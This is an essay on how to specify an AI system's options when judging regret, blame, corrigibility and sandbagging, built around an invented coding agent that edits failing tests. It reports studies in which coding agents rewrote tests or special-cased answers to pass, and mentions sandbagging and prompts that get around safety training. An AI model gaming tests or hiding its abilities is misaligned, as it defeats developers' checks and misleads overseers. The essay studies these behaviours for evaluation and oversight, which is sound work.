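# What an AI system could have done instead: specifying its options for evaluation and oversight

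## What an option set is and which judgements depend on it

An option set is the collection of actions that count as real alternatives for an agent in a given situation. The idea belongs partly to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, and partly to the philosophy of action, where people have long argued over what it takes to be able to do something, or to have been able to do otherwise. It matters for artificial intelligence because most judgements about a system's conduct involve a comparison. Someone who says that a program chose badly is comparing what it did with something else it could have done, and so needs a view, even if unstated, about which other actions were open to it.

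Textbook decision problems list the options, so it is easy to miss that someone has to specify them. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, points out that predicting a rational agent's choice requires knowing which actions it is choosing between, as well as what it believes and wants. Discussing reasons for action in *What Are Our Options?*, Douglas Portmore similarly notes that which option counts as best depends on how broadly or narrowly one construes the options.

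On Schwarz's account, a computer program can have alternatives even though its code and inputs fix what it does. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they think about it, but a hiker at a junction goes left or right depending on what the hiker believes and wants. Decision theory requires only that kind of dependence, not an exemption from cause and effect. Schwarz notes that AI researchers use decision theory widely and assume that an artificial agent's actions can be predicted from its internal architecture and inputs.

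### The parts of an AI agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "AI agent" only for an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment (by creating files, for example) with little or no human oversight. Such an agent is built around a model, usually a large language model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary.

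That function alone does not write files or even produce text. Other code has to split the input into tokens, then repeatedly convert the scores into probabilities and draw the next token. Further code may insert instructions that the user never sees, filter the output, or run programs that the model writes. The scaffold is everything around the model that turns its outputs into actions, including the prompts, tools, memory, permissions and sampling settings.

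A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. For agents of this kind the rule is usually probabilistic, because the scaffold samples tokens at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions on different runs. An engineer can therefore change the policy by changing the sampling settings, without altering the model. A policy describes how often a system takes each action, which is different from what the system could do. A person who never lies may still be able to lie, and an action that occurs once in a thousand runs may be only an accident.

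A monitor is a person or program that watches a system's actions and can block, change or stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly defines control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed, and the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes halting a system that acts in unwanted ways. Monitors are in everyday use. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models describes internal work in which an automatic check blocked some of a coding agent's commands.

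A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If the agent had stopped, the developer would have looked at the bug that afternoon." An evaluator uses an option set to decide which counterfactuals are worth working out.

### An invented coding agent

The following example, which is used throughout, is invented, including its numbers. A developer gives a coding agent software that fails several automated tests and tells the agent to make the tests pass. The developer does this 100 times from the same starting point. In 90 runs, the agent edits the tests so that they pass whatever the software does. In 8 runs, it tries to repair the software, and it succeeds in 2 of them. In the remaining 2 runs, it stops and reports failure. In a variant of the example, a monitor blocks edits to the tests without notifying the agent.

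Coding agents are already known to cheat on tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two standard coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written description of the task. They told the agents to follow the description over the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, passed 76% of the tasks in one set built from realistic software problems, but only 2.9% in a comparable set built from short programming puzzles. Some models mostly rewrote the tests, while others also wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

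Later models do this too. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the scoring in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

### Four judgements and one missing option

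Four judgements about AI systems depend especially on the option set. Regret is the shortfall between what a system achieved and what a chosen alternative would have achieved. Blame means holding a system, or the people who built or deployed it, responsible for an action on the grounds that a better one was available. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction, change or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, means scoring below one's ability on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous skill in a safety test.

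Each of these verdicts on the coding agent can change when an evaluator adds "stop and report" to its options or removes it. For regret, we can calculate the size of the change. Suppose the developer values a working repair at 1, an honest report of failure at 0.4 and everything else at 0. Suppose also that an attempted repair succeeds one time in four, as it did in the eight runs that contained one. (This rate is probably generous, because those may have been the runs in which the agent found a promising lead.) An attempt is then worth 0.25 on average. If the agent could only edit the tests or attempt a repair, its regret was 0 in the eight runs and 0.25 in the ninety where it edited the tests. If it could also stop and report, the best available option was worth 0.4, so its regret rises to 0.15 in the eight runs and 0.4 in the ninety.

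Blame also depends on what else the agent could have done. Someone defending the agent could say that it was told to make the tests pass, and that the only honest way to do so failed three times in four. This defence has some force if the scaffold let a run end only when the tests passed, but very little if the agent could have stopped and reported the failure. This reasoning relies on the Principle of Alternative Possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) says roughly that, under this principle, an agent is morally responsible for an action only if it had the ability to do something else. Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle in 1969, and part of the dispute since then has been about which kind of ability it requires.

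For corrigibility, suppose that the developer sends a message in the middle of a run telling the agent to stop, and the agent carries on. This looks like resistance, but it is poor evidence of resistance if the scaffold restarts the agent automatically until the tests pass, because the agent then had no option to stop. For deliberate underperformance, suppose that an evaluator testing how well the agent repairs code records 2 successes in 100 runs and suspects that it was holding back. The two runs that ended in a report support that suspicion if the evaluator accepts only repair attempts as proper responses, but they look like candour if reporting was a legitimate way to finish.

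Giving an agent the option can change what it does as well as how its conduct is judged. In the main experiments by Zhong and colleagues, agents on the realistic software tasks had to continue for a fixed number of turns, with feedback after each failed submission. The researchers adapted their prompt from one that told agents to stop and explain if they found the tests flawed. On a second set of tasks, in which the tests contradicted one another, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. The researchers then gave the agents a phrase to submit that flagged the task for a human and immediately ended the run. The rates fell to 9% and 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. For the two OpenAI models, at least, adding a working exit to the scaffold reduced cheating to levels that a strict prompt alone had not achieved. However, these tasks had no honest solution, so flagging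 was always the right answer, whereas the invented agent would sometimes give up on a bug that it could have fixed.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, studied the still simpler option of leaving the code alone. They gave five recent models 200 coding tasks in which no change to the code was necessary, as happens when a bug has been fixed but its report is still open. The agents proposed unwanted changes in 35 to 65% of cases. The pattern broke only when instructions explicitly presented inaction as a way to succeed. Doing nothing is about as easy as actions get, but a system may be free to do it and still often fail to. Whether doing nothing then belongs in the system's option set depends on what one means by "can".

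### Senses of "can"

Schwarz remarks that, in one sense, a pianist can play the piano with no piano around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses tennis to draw the same distinction, between general and specific abilities. A trained player at the service line with a racquet and a ball has everything she needs to serve. She has the specific ability to serve, and serving is an option for her. An equally trained player who is miles from a court, with no racquet or ball, lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one, a competence she has even when she has no chance to use it.

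Someone drawing up an option set for a particular moment wants to know a system's specific abilities, while someone testing a model's capabilities usually wants to know its general ones. The two are easy to confuse because every test takes place under particular conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The second player's failure to serve is not evidence that she serves badly, and a coding agent's failure to repair a file it had no permission to change would not show that it lacked the skill to repair it.

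Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities differs slightly from the distinction between general and specific abilities. Internal make-up determines an agent's narrow abilities, so two exact internal duplicates under the same laws of nature share all of them. Wide abilities also depend on surroundings. If one of two duplicate tennis players has a racquet and the other has none, they differ only in their wide abilities. Vihvelin holds that an agent can lack a narrow ability at a given moment and still have the general one. A player under anaesthetic is a plausible example. Her internal state prevents her from serving, but she still has the general ability to serve.

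It is less obvious what counts as inside an AI system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function and treat everything else, including the code that splits text into tokens, as background conditions of the test. The coding agent's permission to edit tests would then belong to its surroundings, whereas it would be part of the system if the boundary were drawn around the whole agent, scaffold included. Harding and Sharadin think the choice is largely a matter of convention, and they suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of it. Applied to the coding agent, their rule would count a permanent monitor as part of the system, but not a monitor that evaluators switch on only for some tests. If the monitor is outside the system, the agent in the variant keeps its narrow ability to edit the tests but loses the wide one.

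Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. In the simple sense, agents are able to do whatever they do, so a person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. Intentional ability requires some control over the result, and philosophers disagree about how much. The two successful repairs show that the coding agent was able, in the simple sense, to repair the software, but they don't show whether it had the kind of control that would let a developer rely on it.

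Harding and Sharadin give an extreme example of the gap, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. Any text, including a correct repair, has some chance of appearing, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 100-token repair would appear about once in 10^470 tries. They hold that very few claims about what this model is able to do are true. Yet an option set that included every output with a chance above zero would include almost every short repair anyone could write.

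Four accounts of ability lead to different rules about what to include in an option set. On the conditional account, a system can do something if it would do it if it tried. The dispositional account requires a lasting disposition to do it when the system tries, which the system may have even while something stops that disposition from showing. On the modal account, a system can do something if doing it is compatible with the facts that the person judging the system holds fixed. On the decision-theoretic account, a system's options are what its own decision can settle, under descriptions available to the system.

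## The conditional account: what the system would do if it tried

The conditional account goes back at least to David Hume, who in 1748 defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He added that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has this power. Hume hoped to show that the old dispute about liberty and necessity was only about words. If "she could have stayed at home" means that she would have stayed if she had willed it, the claim can be true even if earlier causes fixed everything she did.

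G. E. Moore took up the idea in 1912, with choosing in place of willing. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces what happened next. (An agentive modal is a word such as "can" when a speaker uses it to ascribe an ability.) Critics soon found trouble with choosing. People do some things without choosing to beforehand, a deliberate choice can spoil a skilled performance, and a person may choose to do something well within her powers and still fail. Philosophers considered willing, wanting, wishing and intending, and during the 1960s broadly settled on trying. The standard formula is:

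S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

Trying had an advantage over the other candidates because the formula then needs very little theory about how choices lead to actions. On Brian O'Shaughnessy's account, which Kittle treats as representative, to try is to do on purpose whatever one thinks the action needs, while success also depends on the rest of the world. A man twisting the lid of a jar is trying to open it. "Trying" describes the twisting, not an earlier event in his mind, and does not imply that the lid will come off.

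The conditional account also gets most everyday cases right. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that even philosophers who reject it need to explain why it comes so close to being right. And the account explains ability in terms that don't seem to mention ability.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, use a game of darts to show a further strength of the conditional account. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the board, says that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Nothing about her arm or the room rules out a bullseye, so a test based only on possibility would credit her with the ability. The conditional account fits the case better, because it is not clearly true that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, and her claim that she can is equally doubtful. The account also separates ability from likelihood. A small child is about as unlikely to say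 "The world is everything that is the case" as to hit a bullseye, but Susie can say it, and she would succeed if she tried.

The conditional account appeals to evaluators because it distinguishes what a system does not try to do from what it cannot do. On this account, the 90 runs in which the coding agent edited the tests are not evidence that it cannot repair the software, because it was not trying to.

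### The red candy and the missed putt

In 1968 Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, but the aversion rules out that choice, so he is unable to touch them even though the conditional is true. Similarly, a person in a coma cannot go for a walk, but would succeed if they tried, because they would have to be conscious to try.

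The formula fails here because it does not address whether the agent could try. One defence divides ability into psychological and non-psychological parts and treats the formula as an account of only the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that our ordinary notion of ability includes both. Donald Davidson proposed replacing trying with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable, but someone with Lehrer's aversion cannot form the desire either. Mandelkern and colleagues are not wholly convinced that the phobic person would succeed if he tried, given his phobia, but they are willing to grant it.

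The other classic objection comes from J. L. Austin. A good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses, so it is false that he would have sunk it if he had tried. But he surely had the ability to sink it. A defender can answer that the formula concerns only specific abilities. The golfer lacked the specific ability to sink that putt at that moment, but he still had the general ability to sink such putts. Mandelkern and colleagues find this hard to square with ordinary speech. We say that a golfer is able to make this very shot, though he might miss, and under the formula that remark is a contradiction.

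The formula makes the option set too broad in cases like the candy, where it includes actions that the agent could never bring itself to attempt, and too narrow in cases like the putt, where it excludes well-practised actions after a single failure. The coding agent's six failed repairs might be like the missed putt or more like Susie's darts, and no single failure can show which.

### Trying one thing in order to do another

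Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but allow the action tried to differ from the action done. On their "act conditional analysis", S can do A if and only if there is some action B practically available to S such that S would do A if S tried to do B. For example, if David tried to breathe normally for the next five minutes, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe oddly. He can still breathe normally, because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper instead.

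As a rule of thumb, an action is practically available if the agent could reasonably decide on it in order to bring about A or to avoid A. That normally requires the agent to know that the action is a way to do so. Suppose Lizzie may press only one of a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. She can press any of them, including the winner, but it sounds wrong to say that she can win, since she does not know which to press. A bystander who knows that the seventh button wins may still say, truly, that she can win and just has to press the seventh. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "can" has a subjective reading, relative to what the agent knows, and an objective one, relative to all the relevant facts.

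The phobic person could not reasonably decide to take the candy, so taking it is not practically available, and the analysis correctly implies that the person is unable to take it. The golfer counts as able to make his shot if, for example, a freak gust carried the ball away but he would have made the shot by aiming to the right of a certain tree. A weaker player might have missed even with full knowledge of the wind. On this analysis, a general ability requires only that some available action would succeed in enough normal situations, and how many is enough depends on the difficulty of the task. The basketball player Stephen Curry may count as able to make a very hard shot if he makes it half the time.

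The conditional account also defines forced actions. An agent is forced to do A if it would end up doing A whichever available action it tried. The coding agent was therefore forced to edit the tests only if every attempt open to it, including an attempt at repair, would have ended in edited tests. It was not forced to, because in eight runs an attempt at repair left the tests unedited.

The obvious objection is that the analysis is circular, because "practically available" already means something like "able to be tried". The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the analysis does not purport to explain why choosing a candy is available to most people but not to the person Lehrer describes. Mandelkern and colleagues acknowledge the circularity worry and reply that they want to clarify the word "can", not reduce ability to something else. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive Modals and Agentive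 Modality*, accept that reply for a theory of what sentences mean but reject it for a theory of what abilities are, because such a theory would assume the ability to try without explaining it.

Kearl and Wallace also describe Mari, whose phobia prevents her from taking a red candy but whose therapist has misled her into thinking she has no phobia. Mari could reasonably decide to take one, so the subjective reading wrongly implies that she is able to. The objective reading gives the right answer because it counts her phobia among the facts, but the facts that determine her options then already include what she is able to try. Following Barbara Vetter, Kearl and Wallace add that people exercise some abilities without trying, as when a running back spots and slips through a gap in the line.

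Kittle takes the circularity objection further. If trying is simply acting under a more cautious description, then asking whether someone can try repeats the original question. An extra condition that gives a poor account of being able to try will allow new counterexamples like the phobic, while one that gives a good account is already a theory of ability and makes the conditional unnecessary. Roderick Chisholm had added a condition of this kind in 1967, requiring that no prior cause rule out the attempt. Kittle's counterexample is Kasumi, who has a 0.01% chance of getting a phone call at 1:05 telling her that she has won a car. Nothing rules out the call, so nothing rules out her claiming the car at 1:06. But the call never comes, and claiming the car was not in her power.

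Kittle also objects to the appeal to normal situations. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both can memorise a pack of cards, but no single set of conditions is normal for doing so. Kittle thinks the speaker's intentions have to settle which conditions matter. The same applies to AI, where one model may need a prompt that would hinder another, so the claim "The model can repair software" is incomplete until someone specifies the circumstances.

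I see no reply to this objection that saves the reduction of ability to what a system would do if it tried. But an evaluator doesn't need the reduction, only evidence that a system is able to try, gathered separately from evidence about how often its attempts succeed. The coding agent attempted a repair eight times, so at least in this setting nothing like Lehrer's aversion keeps it from trying.

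### What a model must do to count as trying

Kittle's remaining objection is that many things with abilities cannot try. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that a lift can carry three thousand pounds because a person operating it would succeed in making it do so. Kittle replies that an asteroid heading for Earth can cause a mass extinction whether or not anyone tries anything. It is unclear whether language models try in the way people do. Harding and Sharadin avoid this question by defining "trying" with a test that requires no will or intention. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" in this sense.

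A naive way to test a model is to set it one task under one set of conditions and credit it with the ability if it succeeds. One fault of this test is that a single correct answer may be luck. If Kevin claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries, nobody should believe him after one vase. The more reliably he succeeds over a range of vases, the stronger the evidence. How much reliability to demand depends on the capability, and for a harmful one even a single success may be worrying. A single failure is equally weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model may fail an item because of unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads its answer, and defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items.

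Kevin may also have the skill and fail to show it, for instance in a badly lit room. Noam Chomsky called the underlying capacity competence and what someone does with it on a given occasion performance. A model's performance varies a great deal with background conditions such as the prompt and the sampling settings. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which changing how text was split into tokens significantly improved results on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may be unable to answer in the format that a test of false-belief reasoning requires, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative endings.

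A model's defenders could easily abuse this distinction to excuse every failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly proposes that a failure shows a capacity is absent only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having the capacity. Harding and Sharadin require more of the model's defenders, who must find some set of conditions under which the model succeeds reliably.

Even reliable success is not enough if it is a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised which vases are genuine, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. BERT, an early language model, scored well on deciding whether one statement follows from another, but much of its success came from shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion whose words overlapped enough with the premises. ("The lawyer thanked the judge" shares all its words with "The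 judge thanked the lawyer" but does not follow from it.) When researchers built examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that such shortcuts cannot explain success that holds up when circumstances change. Memorisation is a separate problem. GPT-4 turned out to have largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions that researchers were using to test its causal reasoning.

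Harding and Sharadin intend their definition to meet all these demands. Under this definition, a model is able to do A if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the tasks that test for A: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing A, then the model succeeds in doing A. The condition on the model's output replaces "if S tried".

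To check that clause, they propose a two-part behavioural test. The output should change when someone alters the input in a way that matters for A, and stay the same when someone alters it in a way that does not. Suppose a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not.

Now suppose the user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the same sum. The model again answers 57, which is correct, but it would still answer 57 if 23 were replaced with 24. Or suppose the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model picks 57. Rewording the request might then change the number.

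| Request | Answer | After 23 becomes 24 | After rewording the sum | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum alone | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| The sum, with an order to output 57 regardless | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| The sum, with an order to output a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | No |

The evaluator can also test the rival explanation, that the model is repeating the number the user dictated, by having the user dictate a different one. If that explanation is right, the model's answer should change to match. A model can pass the test for trying while getting the sum wrong. If its answers were always one too low, it would answer 56, then 57 after the change, and 56 again after the rewording, so it would count as trying to add and failing.

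The test suits arithmetic better than most other tasks. In translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. Knowing how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorised answer is also hard. And behaviour alone cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same outputs in every condition. Harding and Sharadin accept these limits and expect that evaluators will sometimes have to examine a model's internal states. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) is stricter about competence in the human sense, treating success as only part of the evidence because very different systems can produce the same outputs. That seems right for claims about understanding, but an evaluator can still learn a lot from altered sums about whether a model will keep adding correctly.

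### Discarding the runs that do not count

To apply the definition, an evaluator decides what will count as success, prepares many tasks, and runs the model on them under several sets of background conditions. The evaluator then uses a test fixed in advance to identify which outputs were directed at the capability, and discards the rest. The model has the capability if the remaining outputs reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims when very few outputs remain.

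The conditional account offers an answer to the problem of Mary and Marty. Two models need not share the same normal conditions, because the evaluator can look for the conditions that suit each. The obvious way to cheat would be to write a prompt that contains the answers, but a model that merely repeats them is not trying to do the task, so those outputs don't count.

Distinguishing attempts from successes also helps explain what different techniques do to a model. Harding and Sharadin suggest that showing a model worked examples mainly gets it to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They apply the same distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences between its answers. They argue that this training makes a model much less likely to try to produce hate speech,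 but no worse at producing it when it does try. As evidence, they note that a suitable prompt can get around the training and that modest further training can undo it.

Harding and Sharadin then imagine training that worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. It may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, yet we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Lehrer's candy example raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin respond that they could borrow from Mandelkern and colleagues the requirement that an action be practically available. For a model that produces text, they would measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as carrying out the action.

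That improves on the version for people, because a probability is not itself another ability. It also partly answers Kittle's dilemma. The conditional is still needed, since a prompt that supplies the answers can make correct sums very probable without showing that the model can add. The proposal doesn't specify how probable an attempt has to be.

### Two repairs in eight attempts

The behavioural test for the coding agent is whether its changes depend on the fault in the software. If the developer moved the fault to another file, the edits in a real attempt at repair should move with it. If the developer only reworded the request, the edits should stay much the same. An agent that edits the software's tests could make the same edits wherever the fault was. Harding and Sharadin's test needs one adjustment here, because it compares outputs word for word, and two genuine repairs of the same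 fault will often differ in wording, especially when the scaffold samples tokens at random. The evaluator should instead compare what the changes do.

Suppose that only 8 of 100 runs count as attempts at a repair, and that 2 of them succeed. If the evaluator discards the other 92 runs, the success rate is 2 in 8, or 25%. Without the conditional, it is 2 in 100, or 2%. The higher figure is the fairer measure of skill, since most of the failed runs contain no attempt at a repair. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) does not use a conditional. It counts a task as within a model's capability if the model's overall probability of solving it exceeds a set threshold.

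Two successes in eight attempts is still a poor record. A 50% success rate might be enough to say that Curry can make his hardest shots, but few developers would call an agent able to repair a program when it fails three times in four. The 25% figure is also imprecise, since with only eight attempts a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. It also depends on what counts as trying. If the agent searched seriously for a repair before giving up in the two runs that ended in a report, those runs were failed attempts as well, and the rate drops to 2 in 10.

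All 100 runs also began from the same fault under the same scaffold, so they cover only one task in one set of conditions. The developer could learn much more by using other faults and by forbidding changes to the tests, which should lead the agent to attempt more repairs. If the agent then repaired nine programs in ten, the developer should conclude that it could repair software all along and that the first scaffold had elicited the skill poorly. On the present evidence, the conditional account does not support saying that the agent can repair software.

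Claims about what the agent was able to do in a particular run work differently. Boylan and Schultheis observe in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" has a reading that implies he lifted it and presupposes he tried. In that sense, the agent was able to repair the software in the two runs where it tried and succeeded, and unable to in the six where it tried and failed. In the ninety where it edited the tests, it did not try to repair the software, so the question of whether it was able to, in this sense, does not arise.

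The option set therefore includes "attempt a repair" but not "repair the software", at least for now. Measured against an honest report, the regret in each of the ninety test-editing runs is 0.4. Counting a guaranteed repair as an option would raise it to 1, because such a repair would be worth 1 to the developer.

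## The dispositional account: what the system is built to do

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fragility is a disposition, a lasting property that shows itself only under certain conditions. The obvious definition of fragility has the same form as the conditional account of ability, and it also fails. Under this definition, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if something struck it. In the 2000s several philosophers concluded that ability is linked to trying, but that a simple conditional doesn't capture the link.

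A crystal glass that would turn to steel just before anything hit it is fragile as it stands on the shelf, yet a blow would not break it. Philosophers call the cause of such a change a fink, which removes a disposition in just the conditions that would normally bring it out. A mask leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing, as when foam packaging stuffed into a fragile glass keeps it from breaking. The conditional "if it were struck, it would break" can also be true of something that is not fragile, such as a concrete block attached to a bomb that goes off at a touch.

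Vetter explains in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that the old counterexamples about ability fit this pattern. A gust of wind that carries the golfer's ball away masks an ability the golfer still has. The person who cannot touch red candy resembles a dead electrical wire fitted with a device that would switch it on at a touch. The wire is not now disposed to conduct electricity when touched, although it would if someone touched it.

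### Fara and Vihvelin

Michael Fara proposed in 2008 that S is able to do A in circumstances C if and only if S has a disposition, on trying to do A in C, to do A. Kadri Vihvelin's 2004 version is more detailed. S must have some intrinsic property B (one that S has whatever its surroundings) such that, if S tried to do A and kept B for long enough, the trying and B would together cause S to do A. B must be all that S's own make-up needs to contribute. The requirement that S keep B deals with finks. In 2013 Vihvelin relaxed the formula so that trying has to succeed only in a suitable proportion of test cases, in which S has the means to act and nothing outside S gets in the way.

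Both versions handle masks well. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, point out that people do not lose the ability to do a handstand every time they are drunk or on a shaky boat. Coma patients are a harder case. Fara holds that a thing cannot be disposed to respond to conditions it cannot be in, so a patient who cannot try to raise an arm lacks the ability to raise it. By the same principle, a rubber ball nailed to a wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke replied that whether a ball is bouncy would then depend on whether it is nailed down.

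Vihvelin instead treats many abilities as bundles of dispositions. A patient whose coma only prevents trying may still be disposed to raise an arm if they try, but lack other dispositions in the bundle, such as the disposition to make choices for reasons. Vetter and Jaster answer that a coma could leave all of these mechanisms intact and merely deprive them of input. The patient would then have every disposition needed to add 279 and 315 mentally, but in a good sense still could not do it. Vetter and Jaster conclude that an agent, unlike a glass, must be able to start the process itself. This objection matters less for a bare language model, which does nothing until someone supplies a prompt, than for an agent that has to decide for itself when to act.

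In *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, Clarke finds a different fault in Vihvelin's formula. In his example, the nerves to Sam's right arm are connected but loose, and would disconnect if he tried to raise it. If he tried and the nerves stayed connected, the arm would go up, so the formula seems to imply that he has an ability he lacks. By similar reasoning, a soft-boiled egg would count as disposed to bounce, since it would bounce if it hit the floor and kept its shape.

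The account also has trouble with reliability. A disposition has to show itself fairly regularly, but Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds even though he nearly always fails when he tries. Some artists produce their best work when they have stopped trying to. Vetter and Jaster doubt that adjusting the details will solve all of these problems. They think abilities resemble dispositions but differ slightly in how they relate to what happens in other possible situations.

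### Counting successes across possible situations

Romy Jaster's own proposal keeps the focus on success without treating abilities as dispositions. According to Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, an agent is able to do A if and only if it does A in a high enough share of the relevant possible situations where it intends to do A. In the simple version, that share is a ratio:

success rate = (relevant situations where the agent intends to do A and does it) ÷ (relevant situations where it intends to do A).

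Context affects both which situations are relevant and how high the success rate must be. With a low enough threshold, Bolt's rare fast runs could be enough. If the patient's coma is held fixed, the patient does not intend to raise the arm in any relevant situation, so there are no successes to count.

Jaster distinguishes this rate from the agent's track record, which is the proportion of its actual attempts that succeeded. A track record is only evidence of the rate. Someone who has tried twice, both times in a storm, may have a poor record even if their success rate across possible situations is high.

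The ratio has a mathematical problem, which Clarke also raises against Vihvelin. If infinitely many possible attempts succeed and infinitely many fail, counting them does not give a proportion. Some cases should also count for more than others. Nearly anything would break if a meteorite hit it, so that case should count for little in judging whether something is fragile. An evaluator testing a model can avoid the first problem by choosing a probability distribution over tasks and prompts and sampling from it. The success rate is then well defined, but it depends on the distribution.

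### Whether a masked ability is up to the agent

People usually want to know what an agent was able to do because they want to know what was up to it. Clarke argued in 2009 that an action may not be up to an agent whose ability to do it is masked. Suppose something would stop me if I tried to act, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me. I may still have the capacity to act, but "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

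A defender can reply that the dispositional account describes general abilities, and that the agent in Clarke's example lacks only the specific ability. The account then survives as a theory of competence, but it no longer identifies which actions were open to the agent at the time. Ann Whittle makes a related complaint in *Dispositional Abilities* (2010), arguing that once we distinguish local from global abilities, an analysis of ability establishes neither that freedom is compatible with determinism nor that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise.

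Our practices of blame support Clarke. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, describes a paramedic who knows how to save a patient but is handcuffed to a streetlight and cannot get free in time. The paramedic still has the skill, and nobody would blame him for failing to use it. He would be to blame if he had handcuffed himself so that the patient would die. Turyn therefore holds that a mask excuses an agent only if it actually interfered and the agent was not responsible for its presence.

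### Trained weights and what can mask them

A language model's weights are the natural candidate for Vihvelin's property B. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed while the model runs. Two copies with the same weights have the same dispositions, even in different scaffolds. Cases like Sam's hardly arise inside such a model, because a prompt does not change the weights. A scaffold could still act as a fink for the whole system, for example by passing risky requests to a weaker model. A filter that deletes dangerous answers before the user sees them is a mask, like foam around a glass.

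Like the conditional account, the dispositional account requires someone to specify the circumstances. Salt dissolves in water and nail polish does not, but at a high enough temperature and pressure nail polish dissolves too. Kittle, in *Abilities to do otherwise*, takes this example from Elizabeth Prior and adds that specifying the circumstances does not make an ability less internal. An elderly man may be able to walk short distances on the flat but not down a steep drive, and both are facts about him rather than his location. Similarly, a model may, with the same weights, be able to repair software when it can run the tests but not from a written description alone.

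Safety training is harder to classify than a filter because it changes the model's weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be inside the thing whose disposition it masks. Vetter and Jaster count drunkenness as a mask because it is at least outside the mechanism that produces the handstand. In Vihvelin's terms, a drunk gymnast has lost the narrow ability but kept the general one. A safety-trained model would be in a similar position if training left the mechanism that produces dangerous answers in place but added something that interferes with it. A model that never saw the relevant material would be more like someone who never learned gymnastics.

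### Suppressed skills and absent ones

A model that has a skill but doesn't show it might fail the same test as a model that lacks the skill. Researchers try to tell them apart by training both further and measuring how soon the skill appears. But further training changes the weights, so it may teach the skill instead of uncovering it. A useful experiment needs a comparison model that never learned the skill, or further training on material that could not have taught it.

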